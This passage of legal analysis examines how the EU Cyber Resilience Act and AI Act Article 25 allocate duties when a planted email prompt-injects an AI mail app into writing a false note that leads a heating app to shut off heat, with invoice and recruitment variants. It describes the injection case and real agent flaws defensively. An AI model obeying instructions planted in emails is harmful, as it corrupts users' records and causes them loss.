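A manufacturer's own code is still part of the product when it runs on rented computers. If the thermostat company runs its software on a cloud company's machines, the software is still the thermostat company's remote data processing, and the rented machines are similar to a component. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the security firm SCHUTZWERK, describes the same division in the final guidance, which kept all five of the draft's example products.

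In the draft's banking example, the software layer that receives a customer's payment request from the bank's app is remote data processing, but the ledger that records the payment is not, because it does not deal directly with the app. However, the Commission warns that an attacker who tampered with the ledger could change what the app shows the customer. The bank must therefore protect the connection and verify the responses that the app receives.

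The heating app can't follow the family's plans without the shared store, which the platform built for all its apps, so the store resembles the e-reader's online storage. The heating company therefore has to check the platform as a supplier. The mail app is more like an outside system whose errors the heating app must be ready for, because it is not a component of the heating app and the heating company did not choose it.

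### Risks that the product must handle itself

A manufacturer must carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment, reduce the risks it finds, and keep the assessment in the product's technical documents. The Act requires a level of security appropriate to the product's purpose and foreseeable use, whereas companies usually decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that under the final guidance a manufacturer cannot use its commercial strategy or costs to justify a remaining risk.

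Some risk may remain, since no product is perfectly secure. But if the available measures are not enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. This rule is useful for a weakness with no fix, such as prompt injection. The mail app's maker has to limit what the model can do when an injection succeeds, for example by preventing the app from overwriting records it did not create.

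Under the March draft, the manufacturer must identify risks that start outside the product and reduce them through the product's own design, but it does not have to control what happens outside the product. In the draft's example, an intruder gets into the systems behind a product and sends it malicious commands. The manufacturer could require cryptographic proof of where commands come from, check changes to settings, or raise an alert when the product behaves oddly.

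Proof of origin would not have saved the pipes, because the note really did come from the mail app. The draft has a more helpful example, in which a bank adds another company's support chat to its app. An attacker might use the chat to send customers malicious content, so the Commission suggests isolating the chat from the banking functions, controlling the flow of data between them, and validating the content. The heating app could do this kind of validation by checking a motion sensor or messaging the family.

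According to the draft guidance, a manufacturer cannot transfer cybersecurity risk or responsibility to users or third parties. Instructions can support safe use but cannot make up for poor design. SCHUTZWERK's account of the final guidance confirms this for users, adding that a manufacturer cannot use a vague disclaimer to shift an unresolved design problem to the customer. A note to "operate in trusted networks only" cannot replace a login on the controls. A manufacturer may still limit a product to a protected environment if that environment is real and documented.

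The evidence about how the final guidance treats outside risks and third parties is less direct. SCHUTZWERK reports that the manufacturer must still assess a third party's storage as a dependency, and Thomas Murray reports that the guidance still separates external dependencies from components. Both reports are consistent with the draft's rule that the product must cope with what comes from outside, but neither repeats the draft's wording.

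The rule weakens Anthropic's defence of the calendar flaw, which was that the user had given permission. Claude Desktop is installed software, and the Act also requires products to have a secure default configuration. A company could still argue that running commands without prompts is an intended use that the user has chosen, but it would then have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable for that use. ServiceNow's agents, which caused a similar problem through their default settings, are part of an online service and could fall outside the Act.

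### Checking suppliers and reporting flaws

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, so that those components do not compromise the product's security. Under the draft, the manufacturer works out what the product needs from the component, then checks that the component provides it, with effort that matches the risk. It can use technical documents and certificates, and run its own tests where appropriate. For online services, it can also write security guarantees into the contract.

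The makers of the mail and heating apps send text to the same language model over the internet. Neither built the model, so each must treat it much like a component. The mail app's maker should ask how often planted text misleads the model and should test the model with hostile emails. The maker also needs to know when the provider replaces the model. Under the draft, a major change to a supplier's online service does not make the product legally new, but the manufacturer may have to redo its risk assessment, add controls or change supplier.

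The model provider may thus face demands for evidence without having duties of its own under the Act. A large customer will have more leverage in making those demands than a two-person app company. Thomas Murray also advises buyers not to accept a cloud provider's certificate in place of their vendor's own checks. This is sensible because a buyer can learn little from the certificate about how the vendor uses the cloud.

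Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to the component's maker or maintainer and share any software fix it has developed. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the final guidance drops the duty to report if the manufacturer can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the vulnerability.

The draft limits this duty to flaws in the component itself. It does not cover flaws that arise only from how the manufacturer combined the component with other code, although the Commission encourages manufacturers to pass on what they learn. The frozen pipes resulted from how the parts were combined. If the heating company found that notes from the shared store arrive without any sign of where their content came from, the law might not require it to report anything. It would also have no duty to warn the mail app's maker, because the mail app is not one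 of its components.

### Integrity and harm to other services

The European Union's *Annex I Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2024) sets out the security properties that products must have, based on their risk assessments. The integrity requirement says that a product must protect the data it stores, transmits or otherwise processes, as well as commands, programs and settings, from changes the user has not authorised. The product must also report corruption.

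In the worked case, the mail app overwrote some of the family's records on a stranger's instructions. The family had let the app file its mail but had not authorised a stranger to decide what it destroyed, so this looks like a breach of the integrity requirement. The false note is a harder case because it was a new record and changed no existing ones. A regulator could reasonably argue, however, that the planted text altered the app's instructions and that the same requirement protects commands.

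A product must also minimise its negative effect on the "availability of services provided by other devices or networks". The typical example is a hijacked camera that joins thousands of others in flooding a website with traffic. The requirement would apply if the mail app sent so many requests to the shared store that other apps could not use it. A false sentence in the store would not trigger it, because every service would still be available.

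The natural reading is that this requirement protects other services from interruption and does not cover whether the data they receive is true. The family might argue that the heating became unavailable, since the house had none, but the boiler and the heating app both worked, and the app turned off the heat because of the data it read. The argument is even weaker in variant (b), where the payment app stays available and pays a false invoice.

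The annex also has a general requirement that a product provide "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". According to the Commission's draft, this covers risks that the more specific requirements do not fully address. A regulator could use it against a mail app that lets strangers write convincing notes into a household's store, because frozen pipes are a foreseeable loss to the app's own user. This reading is plausible, but the draft deals mainly with risks to the product itself, and its examples don't include an app that misleads another app.

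Variant (a), the misread date, is a borderline case under the Act. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and an ordinary date bug may not be one. But the Commission does not limit risk to attacks, since the draft also asks manufacturers to plan for power failures that interrupt an online service. The heating app's maker may therefore have to consider bad records whatever their cause. The mail app's maker is less likely to be responsible under the Act, because the mail app's error concerns accuracy and may have no connection with security.

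### What applies now and what starts in December 2027

Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer has had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in its products, meaning ones that an attacker has used, and severe incidents affecting the products' security. It must send these reports to its national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers products already on the market and continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them.

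The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the event. Under the guidance, that means it has made a prompt first assessment and is reasonably certain of what happened. It must then send the following:

- an early warning within 24 hours;
- a fuller notification within 72 hours;
- a final report, due within 14 days of a fix or other mitigating measure for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

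The manufacturer must also inform affected users. ENISA's reporting platform opened the day the duty began. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so companies need their own records to prove they reported on time.

If the family's pipes had burst this winter, the maker of an installed mail app would have had to report the planted email once it was reasonably certain that an attacker had exploited its product. It might never become certain, because the family would first call a plumber, then perhaps the heating company, which might see only that its app had acted on a note. The heating company would have to report a flaw in someone else's software only if an attacker had exploited it in the heating company's own product.

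The remaining main duties, including the risk assessment and the annex's security requirements, apply from 11 December 2027. A product placed on the market before that date becomes subject to them only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Under the final guidance, whether a modification is substantial depends on its effect on security and purpose, so a small update can qualify. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that materially alters the flow of data in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in the original risk assessment. An update that makes a heating app read the shared store instead of following a fixed schedule could well meet that description.

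Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities for a support period that reflects how long people are expected to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the expected use is shorter. Boiler controllers often last longer than that, so their makers may need to support them for longer. As part of this work, manufacturers must keep a list of the product's software components, which can also serve as evidence after an accident. A required support period would be an improvement for connector servers, some of which disappear within days, but many of those are online services to which the requirement may not apply.

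The highest fines are 15 million euros or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. A manufacturer can face a fine before anyone is hurt and without a victim suing. The family doesn't receive the money, and the Act doesn't provide compensation for the pipes. But a breach of the Act may help the family show that a product was defective under product liability law.

### The worked case, party by party

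Suppose the pipes burst in the winter of 2028, when the whole Act applies, and that the platform and both apps are new products.

The heating company has the clearest duty. Its app and boiler controller are a product, and the shared store is a known source of risk. The company must prevent a bad record from causing serious harm, whoever wrote the record. It cannot rely on a line in the manual telling the family to check what their other apps have saved. A regulator would have to decide whether a false record is a cybersecurity risk, but there is a strong case that one planted by an attacker is.

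The maker of the mail app must secure its own product and the data that the product handles. It would probably be in breach over the overwritten records and may be over the note. Its duty to protect the heating app is much weaker, since the only requirement specifically about other devices concerns availability. If the mail app is only a connector on a server, its maker may have no duty under the Act.

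The model provider is probably not a manufacturer in this case, because it supplies its model online as a general service. The two app makers must check the provider as a supplier. The provider could be a manufacturer if users downloaded the model and ran it themselves. However, the Act's definition of software refers to computer code, and it is unclear how far that covers the numerical weights that make up most of such a model.

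If the platform sells the family a smart speaker or supplies an installed app, it is a manufacturer, and the shared store it built for that product probably counts as remote data processing. The platform must then protect the family's records from unauthorised changes. The Act also lists general-purpose virtual assistants for smart homes among its "important products", whose manufacturers face stricter checks before sale.

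The platform may even have to check the mail app. If the assistant uses an outside connector to perform one of its own functions, the connector resembles the support chat in the bank's app, and the platform must treat it like a component. The platform would argue that the assistant works without the mail app and that the family chose to add it. That argument is stronger for an obscure app the family found on its own than for one the platform advertises as a feature of the assistant.

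The Act does little for the rejected applicant in variant (c). The employer's ranking tool may run in a browser and fall outside the Act. Even if the tool is an installed product, the Act gives her no right to compensation or to know that a false note lowered her ranking.

### Platforms that are purely online services

A platform that the family uses only through a web browser can fall outside the Act. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, may apply instead. It requires organisations in listed sectors to manage risks to their networks and information systems and to report significant incidents. The European Commission's draft cites NIS2 when explaining why the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover cloud computing in general.

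Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a regulator assesses whether a product's design is secure, while under NIS2 it assesses whether an organisation manages its systems well. NIS2 is in one respect broader on harm to others, because it requires companies to limit the impact of incidents on their customers and on other services. An incident can involve the integrity or authenticity of data as well as its availability, so a planted email that corrupts a household's records could count. If the only result were one family's burst pipes, the incident would probably not be significant enough to require a report.

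A household assistant may not fall within any of the sectors listed in NIS2. The list includes cloud computing services, but it defines them in terms of shared pools of computing resources, which is an awkward description of a service that stores notes and runs a chatbot. It also includes online marketplaces, and a platform through which consumers buy other companies' apps is more likely to qualify as one. NIS2 also leaves out most small companies. A small platform that works only in a browser might therefore be subject to neither NIS2 nor the Cyber Resilience Act, even though its store connects other companies' products.

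Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor NIS2 clearly requires a platform to label notes with the true source of their content, although labelling prevented the largest loss in the numerical example. A regulator could treat labels as part of an appropriate level of security for an installed assistant, or as part of good risk management under NIS2, but a platform could fairly argue that nobody had told it labels were required.

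### Objections from industry and open-source developers

In *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE argued that the term "remote data processing" should cover only processing that the product needs, that is explicitly linked to its functions, and that the manufacturer developed or had another company develop for it. It also asked the Commission to exclude general-purpose cloud services, arguing that NIS2 already requires a high level of security from them.

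The Commission accepted much of this. In the e-reader example, standard online storage does not count as the manufacturer's remote data processing. But the Commission counts any function, including those that only support the product's performance, and it expects manufacturers to check the standard services they use. This compromise avoids regulating the same cloud service through every product that uses it, but it makes small companies responsible for checking very large suppliers, which may tell them little. The draft reduces this work by letting manufacturers reuse evidence that a supplier meets NIS2 or recognised security standards.

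Companies also complain about the number of EU digital laws. *Cybersecurity Simplification Strategy*, published by it-daily, describes growing controversy over the combined burden of the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act, the data protection rules and others. The Commission presents its guidance as part of an effort to simplify these laws. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can generally also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity rule. But the July guidance leaves the overlap between the two laws for possible later guidance, which makers of AI assistants need more than most companies do.

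Late standards are a more practical problem. A product that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. No such standard was available in late July 2026, and the Commission had proposed moving back the deadlines for writing them. The two core standards were due by 31 October 2026 and some others not until 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties begin. Manufacturers can comply without a standard, but small firms then have to interpret broad requirements themselves. In response, the Commission included 67 examples in the guidance and wrote it with small firms in mind.

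Open-source developers had a more basic objection. They often work without pay on code that anyone may use and change, and companies build that code into commercial products. When the EU was drafting the law, the Python Software Foundation, which supports the widely used Python programming language, warned that it could become liable for products that earned it nothing.

The final Act addresses much of that objection. Orrick explains that free open-source software is not on the market merely because someone publishes it, and that people who contribute code without controlling its releases are not responsible for it. Organisations that support such software over the long term, known as stewards, have lighter duties and cannot be fined. According to Orrick, a company that offers both a free and a paid version of open-source software has a steward's duties for the free one. A company that puts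 free open-source code into its product must exercise due diligence over that code.

This works when a company integrates the code, because that company can test it and pay for repairs. It works less well for assistants, because if the family installs a free mail-filing extension published by a volunteer, no company has integrated anything. The extension could count as commercial if its publisher charged for it or required users' personal data for its own purposes, but a genuine volunteer project has no manufacturer under the Act, so nobody would have had a duty to secure the software that wrote the false note. The heating company would still have to protect its product against bad records, whether or not the software that wrote them is regulated.

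## Roles and cooperation under the EU AI Act

Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act depend on the product. Under the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, they depend on a company's role and on how risky the use of the AI system is. The same company can have many duties for a tool that ranks job applicants and almost none for a mail filter running on the same model. Article 25 of the AI Act, which lawmakers amended in July 2026, covers cooperation between the companies in an AI value chain.

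### Roles and risk levels

A provider develops an AI system, or has another company develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. The family in the worked case is neither, because the Act leaves out people who use AI for purely personal reasons. A company that supplies a general-purpose model is also a provider, but its duties concern the model, not the systems others build on it.

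The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets the strictest requirements for high-risk systems. For limited-risk systems, companies mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Most other systems are not subject to special requirements.

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on lifts and medical devices. An AI system that is a safety component of a product covered by these laws is high-risk if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, let people oversee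 it, and show that it complies before selling it.

### What a model provider owes the firms that build on it

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems. It must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. This duty does not depend on how risky the finished system is. If the makers of the mail app and the heating app build the model into their products, the model provider owes the documentation to both.

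Annex XII sets out the minimum content of the documentation. Much of it is what an engineer needs to connect the model, such as its intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence, input formats and maximum input length, and how it can interact with outside software. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the training data. The annex does not specifically require figures on how often planted text misleads the model, which is what the mail app's maker most needs to know.

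The maker could reply that susceptibility to planted text is a limitation, so the general requirement covers it, and this is probably the better reading. But the model provider might meet that requirement by stating that all language models are susceptible. This is true, but some models resist such attacks far better than others, and the statement would not help anyone choose between them. Schnurr suggests starting from the documentation template in the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for model providers. He expects makers of high-risk systems to need more, because the template covers all general-purpose models.

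Providers of free open-source models with public weights do not have to provide this documentation unless the model carries "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers of models with systemic risk, open-source or not, must also test them against attacks, reduce the systemic risks they find and report serious incidents. Systemic risk means large-scale harm, so the flooding of one house is far too small to count.

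An app maker can also become a model provider by modifying someone else's model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sought views on the scope of model providers' duties in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025). Guidelines published by the Commission in July 2025 set a rough threshold, under which the modifier becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The new provider's duties cover only the modification.

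Few app makers will come near this threshold. Suppose the original training took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so that the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. Training a model of 100 billion parameters once through ten million tokens of sample email takes very roughly 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/200,000 of the threshold. The mail app's maker could make the model much easier to fool by training it on badly chosen examples and still not become a model provider. The amount of computing is easy to measure but is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's behaviour.

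The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. An app maker who receives thin documentation can complain to the AI Office, but has no tested way to find out how much detail is enough.

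### Three ways to become the provider of a high-risk system

The provider of a high-risk system is usually the company that developed it. Under Article 25(1), an importer, distributor, deployer or other company takes over that role if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A recruitment agency that sells another firm's ranking tool under its own brand is an example. The agency and the original maker can divide the work differently by contract.
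- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

The rule on changed purpose can apply to customers who may not think of themselves as AI companies. Suppose an employer tells its general-purpose AI office assistant to read applications and rank the candidates. Schnurr thinks this would probably make the employer the provider. The employer would then have to carry out the risk management, documentation and assessment required of a software maker, for a system whose inner workings it cannot see.

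The rule on substantial modification could apply when someone connects products. For example, the maker of a ranking tool may have assessed it with CVs uploaded by hand. If the employer's IT consultant then lets it read a shared store that a mail app also fills, the tool gains a source of error that the assessment left out. Whether this change is substantial depends on what the maker planned for, but the employer or the consultant could well become the provider by making the connection.

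A product manufacturer counts as the provider of a high-risk AI system if the system is a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws listed in the Act and reaches the market under the manufacturer's name.

### What changed in July 2026

When another company rebrands, modifies or repurposes a system, the first provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must still help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, specifies what help the first provider must give and adds a penalty. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the Commission's online copy of the article, marks the amended passages. The table compares them with the 2024 text.

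| | Original wording | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help that the first provider owes the new one | Necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance | The same, including, where relevant, technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing |
| Opt-out for a first provider that has ruled out high-risk use | No duty to hand over documentation | No duty to cooperate or to hand over documentation |
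| Suppliers that need a written agreement with the provider of a high-risk system | Suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components or processes | The same, with AI models added |
| Fines | No EU-wide maximum for breaches of Article 25 | Up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover |

The duty to disclose known failure modes is the most useful addition for a stack. A company that knows text in an email can steer the general assistant it sells would have to tell an employer who turned that assistant into a recruitment tool. Under the old wording, the company could have disputed whether this information was "necessary".

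The assistant's maker can avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Some companies' terms already come close, such as the OpenAI clause on hiring decisions described earlier. An employer that ignores such a clause becomes the provider and loses its right to the maker's help. That is reasonable for a customer that broke a clear promise, but it is harder on the job applicants, who never saw the clause and lose the protection that better information would have given them.

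Suppliers have a duty under Article 25(4) even if nobody has changed the system. The provider of a high-risk system and each third party whose model, tool or service the system uses must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs in order to comply. The original text already implied that general-purpose models were included, because its exemption for open-source components did not cover them. The amendment makes this explicit by referring to models, and it adds fines. Both changes match what MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported from the negotiations, where parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to model providers and make breaches punishable.

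Breaches can therefore lead to fines, with some limits. For small and medium-sized companies, and now for slightly larger "small mid-caps", the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. An app maker with a turnover of 2 million euros risks at most 60,000 euros, while a platform with a turnover of 100 billion risks 3 billion. The new provision also covers the obligations of "providers and operators". The Act defines operators as providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. A company that supplies a calendar service with no AI in it may be none of these. It would have to sign an agreement, but only the other party would clearly risk a fine.

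Trade secrets are another source of dispute. Article 25(5) protects them, but it refers only to the duties of first providers and product manufacturers. Protection for suppliers comes from Recital 88 in the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but does not itself create rights.

### The postponed dates

Article 25 is in the same chapter as the other high-risk rules, so its duties start on the same dates. The original Act set August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, including recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to Cooley, a law firm, the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have applied to the listed uses. Nobody can be fined before December 2027 for refusing to cooperate under Article 25.

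Lawmakers said late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

A high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption includes later copies of the same type and model, so a ranking tool first sold in November 2027 could stay outside the rules for years. The applicant's protection could therefore depend on when the employer's supplier launched its product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

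The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them among the guidelines planned for 2026. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), noted in June that the AI Office was still developing them. They do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The AI Office may also write voluntary model contract terms. Until it does, companies have to guess how far up the stack the written agreements must go.

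### Following the contracts

Schnurr's June 2026 paper, also for CERRE, is mostly about that question. He compares two ways for information to reach the provider of a high-risk system. In a bilateral arrangement, each supplier deals directly with that provider. In a sequential one, each company gets information from its own suppliers and passes on what the next company needs.

Suppose the ranking tool uses an assistant made by one company and a model made by another. Under bilateral cooperation, the tool's maker signs agreements with both companies. Under sequential cooperation, it signs only with the assistant's maker, which obtains the model information. If the assistant combines four models and can call twenty outside services, bilateral cooperation takes 25 agreements, many of them with suppliers that would have no other reason to deal with the tool's maker.

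The wording of Article 25(4) favours the bilateral arrangement, as Schnurr acknowledges, because it mentions only agreements between the supplier and the provider of the high-risk system. He finds some support for the other view in Recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system" and so suggests that the provider must have actively built the input in. However, the article uses the broader phrase "used or integrated", and an article normally prevails over a recital.

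Services that an agent calls only while running are the hardest case. The ranking tool might look up a candidate's former employer through a search engine that the tool's maker never selected. The search company has no practical occasion to sign a written agreement, and Schnurr considers one infeasible here. The open-source exemption usually does not help, because most free web services are not open source.

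He therefore proposes that the duty arise only if the supplier and the provider of the high-risk system have a direct contract concerning that system. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk use in their terms, but this would not protect a supplier that marketed its product for high-risk uses or otherwise knew of the use and accepted it. The provider could ask only for information it needs to meet a specific duty, and could ask for more about inputs that affect the system's risks more.

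His main argument is that if any web service could acquire high-risk duties because an agent called it, rules meant for a small class of systems would spread through ordinary software. Cautious suppliers might then refuse to serve high-risk uses, including medicine, where AI can do a lot of good.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave the research series support or input. CERRE states that its members bear no responsibility for the paper, and the views are Schnurr's own. Still, Apple and Microsoft supply services to very large numbers of software makers, so a narrow duty would save them work. Small suppliers would also benefit. The practical problem Schnurr describes is real whoever paid for the research, because nobody can sign a contract with a company they cannot identify.

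### Reaching further up the chain

Schnurr cites work by Engler and Renda and by Allison and colleagues, who conclude that in complex value chains the maker of a high-risk system cannot meet its obligations alone. Allison and colleagues propose "value chain accountability", under which other companies and affected people can hold everyone in the chain to account. Schnurr also draws on Cobbe, Veale and Singh's "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see the rest of its supply chain.

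On this view, a duty limited to direct contracts does not reach far along the supply chain. A model provider that sells through a cloud company would owe the ranking tool's maker nothing under Article 25(4). The cloud company would have to obtain the information through its own contract, and the Act does little to help it. Schnurr admits that Article 25(4) largely leaves out these earlier links and asks for guidance on them. He also accepts that unequal bargaining power can undermine these agreements and that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident, when the provider needs it most.

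Limiting the duty to direct contracts is also hard to reconcile with his own test for how much a provider may ask for. If an input's influence on risk justifies a request, the case for including the language model will often be strongest, because it reads the CVs and can be misled by them. The limit would exclude the model whenever it is sold through a reseller, so a company could reduce its duties by selling that way. The Article 53 documentation would still be available, since it does not depend on a contract, but it is only general.

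Parliament's changes move partway towards the broader view. They name models, list failure modes and add fines, but do not settle whether the supplier needs a direct contract. A workable guideline could require every company whose product has a large influence on the risk to supply information, while letting that information pass through existing contracts. For run-time services, it could put the burden on the ranking tool's maker, who can limit the agent to an approved list of services or treat any others as unverified. Security agencies already recommend similar lists.

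### Article 15 and poisoned data

Much of the information these companies share would help the provider comply with Article 15, which requires a high-risk system to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against attacks such as data poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the data used to train a model, and inputs designed to make the model err.

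The rival candidate's false note poisons the employer's store in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Act uses the term more narrowly. The ranking tool reads the note while it is running and does not learn from it, so the note is not poisoned training data. The note also doesn't fit well as an input that makes the model err, because the model draws the right conclusion from a false fact. If an applicant really had withdrawn, ranking her last would be correct.

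The article's robustness requirement fits better. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that come from interaction with people or other systems. A false record from another app is such an error, whether an attacker planted it or a bug produced it, so a recruitment version of the misread date in variant (a) would count too. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. For a ranking tool, a suitable plan would be to write to any applicant whom the store lists as withdrawn and ask her to confirm.

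Schnurr lists what suppliers could share for this purpose, including typical performance, events that make it worse, known vulnerabilities and existing safeguards. Some of this would also be useful to an attacker. He suggests that suppliers could give the most sensitive details to a regulator or a trusted third party instead of the provider, but finds that Article 25(4) does not currently provide a separate legal basis for that. The supplier and provider could agree to have a third party check the details and report the result to the provider.

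Products that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements are treated as also meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15. The European Parliament and Council have now repeated this rule in Article 42 of the AI Act to make it easier to find.

The shortcut does not cover accuracy or robustness. That is fortunate here because, as discussed in the previous section, the Cyber Resilience Act barely addresses one app passing a false statement to another. A provider could meet that Act's cybersecurity requirements and still have to explain why its ranking tool relied on an unconfirmed note. The shortcut is also unavailable for a ranking tool that runs only in a browser and falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

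### The frozen pipes

How the Act applies to the family's case depends almost entirely on whether the heating app is high-risk. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of heating, but that category covers critical infrastructure such as a district heating network, not one family's boiler. The app could therefore be high-risk only under the rules for regulated products.

Gas boilers are among those products, so an AI system that served as a boiler's safety component could be high-risk. The 2026 amendments make this less likely for the family's heating app, which is meant to save energy. A component has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used only for convenience, automation or better performance do not count. If the controller needs an outside assessment only because of its radio, that assessment does not count towards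 high-risk status under the amended Act either.

The family has one decent counterargument. Under the Act, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever its maker intended, and the definition also mentions danger to property. Turning off the heat in freezing weather can burst pipes and could be dangerous for a frail person. The heating company would answer that the app is an accessory to the boiler, not a component of it, and that a boiler is not unsafe just because it is off. The company probably has the better argument, but Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the Commission's draft reads the test for regulated products broadly and may include more systems than businesses expect.

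If the app is not high-risk, Article 15 and the written agreements do not apply, and no provider owes the family a risk assessment under the AI Act. The general-purpose model provider must still give both app makers its documentation. Schnurr points out that the EU's market surveillance rules cover AI systems of every risk level and require a provider to tell the authorities if it has reason to believe that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The heating company may have to make such a report once it learns that its app left a house without heat in a frost, which could protect other families but would not help this one.

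Variant (b) is similar. Paying invoices is not one of the uses listed in Annex III, so a false note that costs a business 40,000 euros leads to no high-risk duties, although the loss is more than twice the family's. The Act's categories reflect danger to people's health, safety and rights rather than the amount of money lost.

### The rejected applicant

The rules do apply in variant (c), at least to a ranking tool that is new after December 2027, because software that evaluates candidates is on the list of high-risk uses. Some listed systems are not classed as high-risk if they do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task, but this exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. Ranking candidates by their personal details almost certainly counts as profiling.

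The maker of the ranking tool is the provider. It has to consider how records in a shared store could go wrong, make the tool resilient to such errors, and let a person oversee the results. It needs written agreements with the platform that supplies the store and probably with the model provider. A national authority will normally supervise the tool. If the platform offered its own ranking tool based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it instead, so the regulator responsible for the same false note could depend on who built the software.

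As the deployer, the employer must ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose, to the extent that it controls that data. This duty fits the case closely, because the employer owns the store and chose to let the mail app write to it. A record that a candidate has withdrawn is poor evidence for a hiring decision if it comes from an email she did not send. But the requirement was plainly not written with forged emails in mind, and the employer could fairly argue that the data was relevant, though false.

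The employer must tell her that it is using a high-risk system on her application. If a decision based on the tool's output seriously affects her, she can ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. She might discover the error this way, because a proper explanation would reveal that the tool had recorded her as withdrawn. She can also complain to the authority, but other laws cover compensation.

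The weakest point is still the link between the two apps. The maker of the mail app sells a general filing tool to many customers, and the ranking company never chose it. The mail app hardly fits the description of a service that the ranking tool uses, even though the tool acts on data the mail app wrote. Under Schnurr's proposal, the mail app's maker would have no duty to cooperate, since it has no contract with the ranking company. Even the broader reading would require only information and assistance. An agreement could oblige the maker to disclose that its app accepts claims from strangers' emails, but Article 25 does not require the maker to change that behavior.

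The European Commission could change this by treating connected apps as a single system. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation in May. The law firms Arthur Cox and Pinsent Masons highlight how the draft treats linked AI agents that serve a high-risk purpose and components that jointly influence a decision. If regulators assessed the mail app and the ranking tool together, the assessment would cover the false note, which separate assessments would miss. But the combination would need a provider, and that could be the employer, who assembled it. The platform would be only a supplier, even though it can see both apps.

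## Strict liability under the EU Product Liability Directive

Regulators can fine companies under the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, but none of that money would pay the family's plumber. Compensation comes from liability law. The EU has rewritten its liability rules for defective products in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product.

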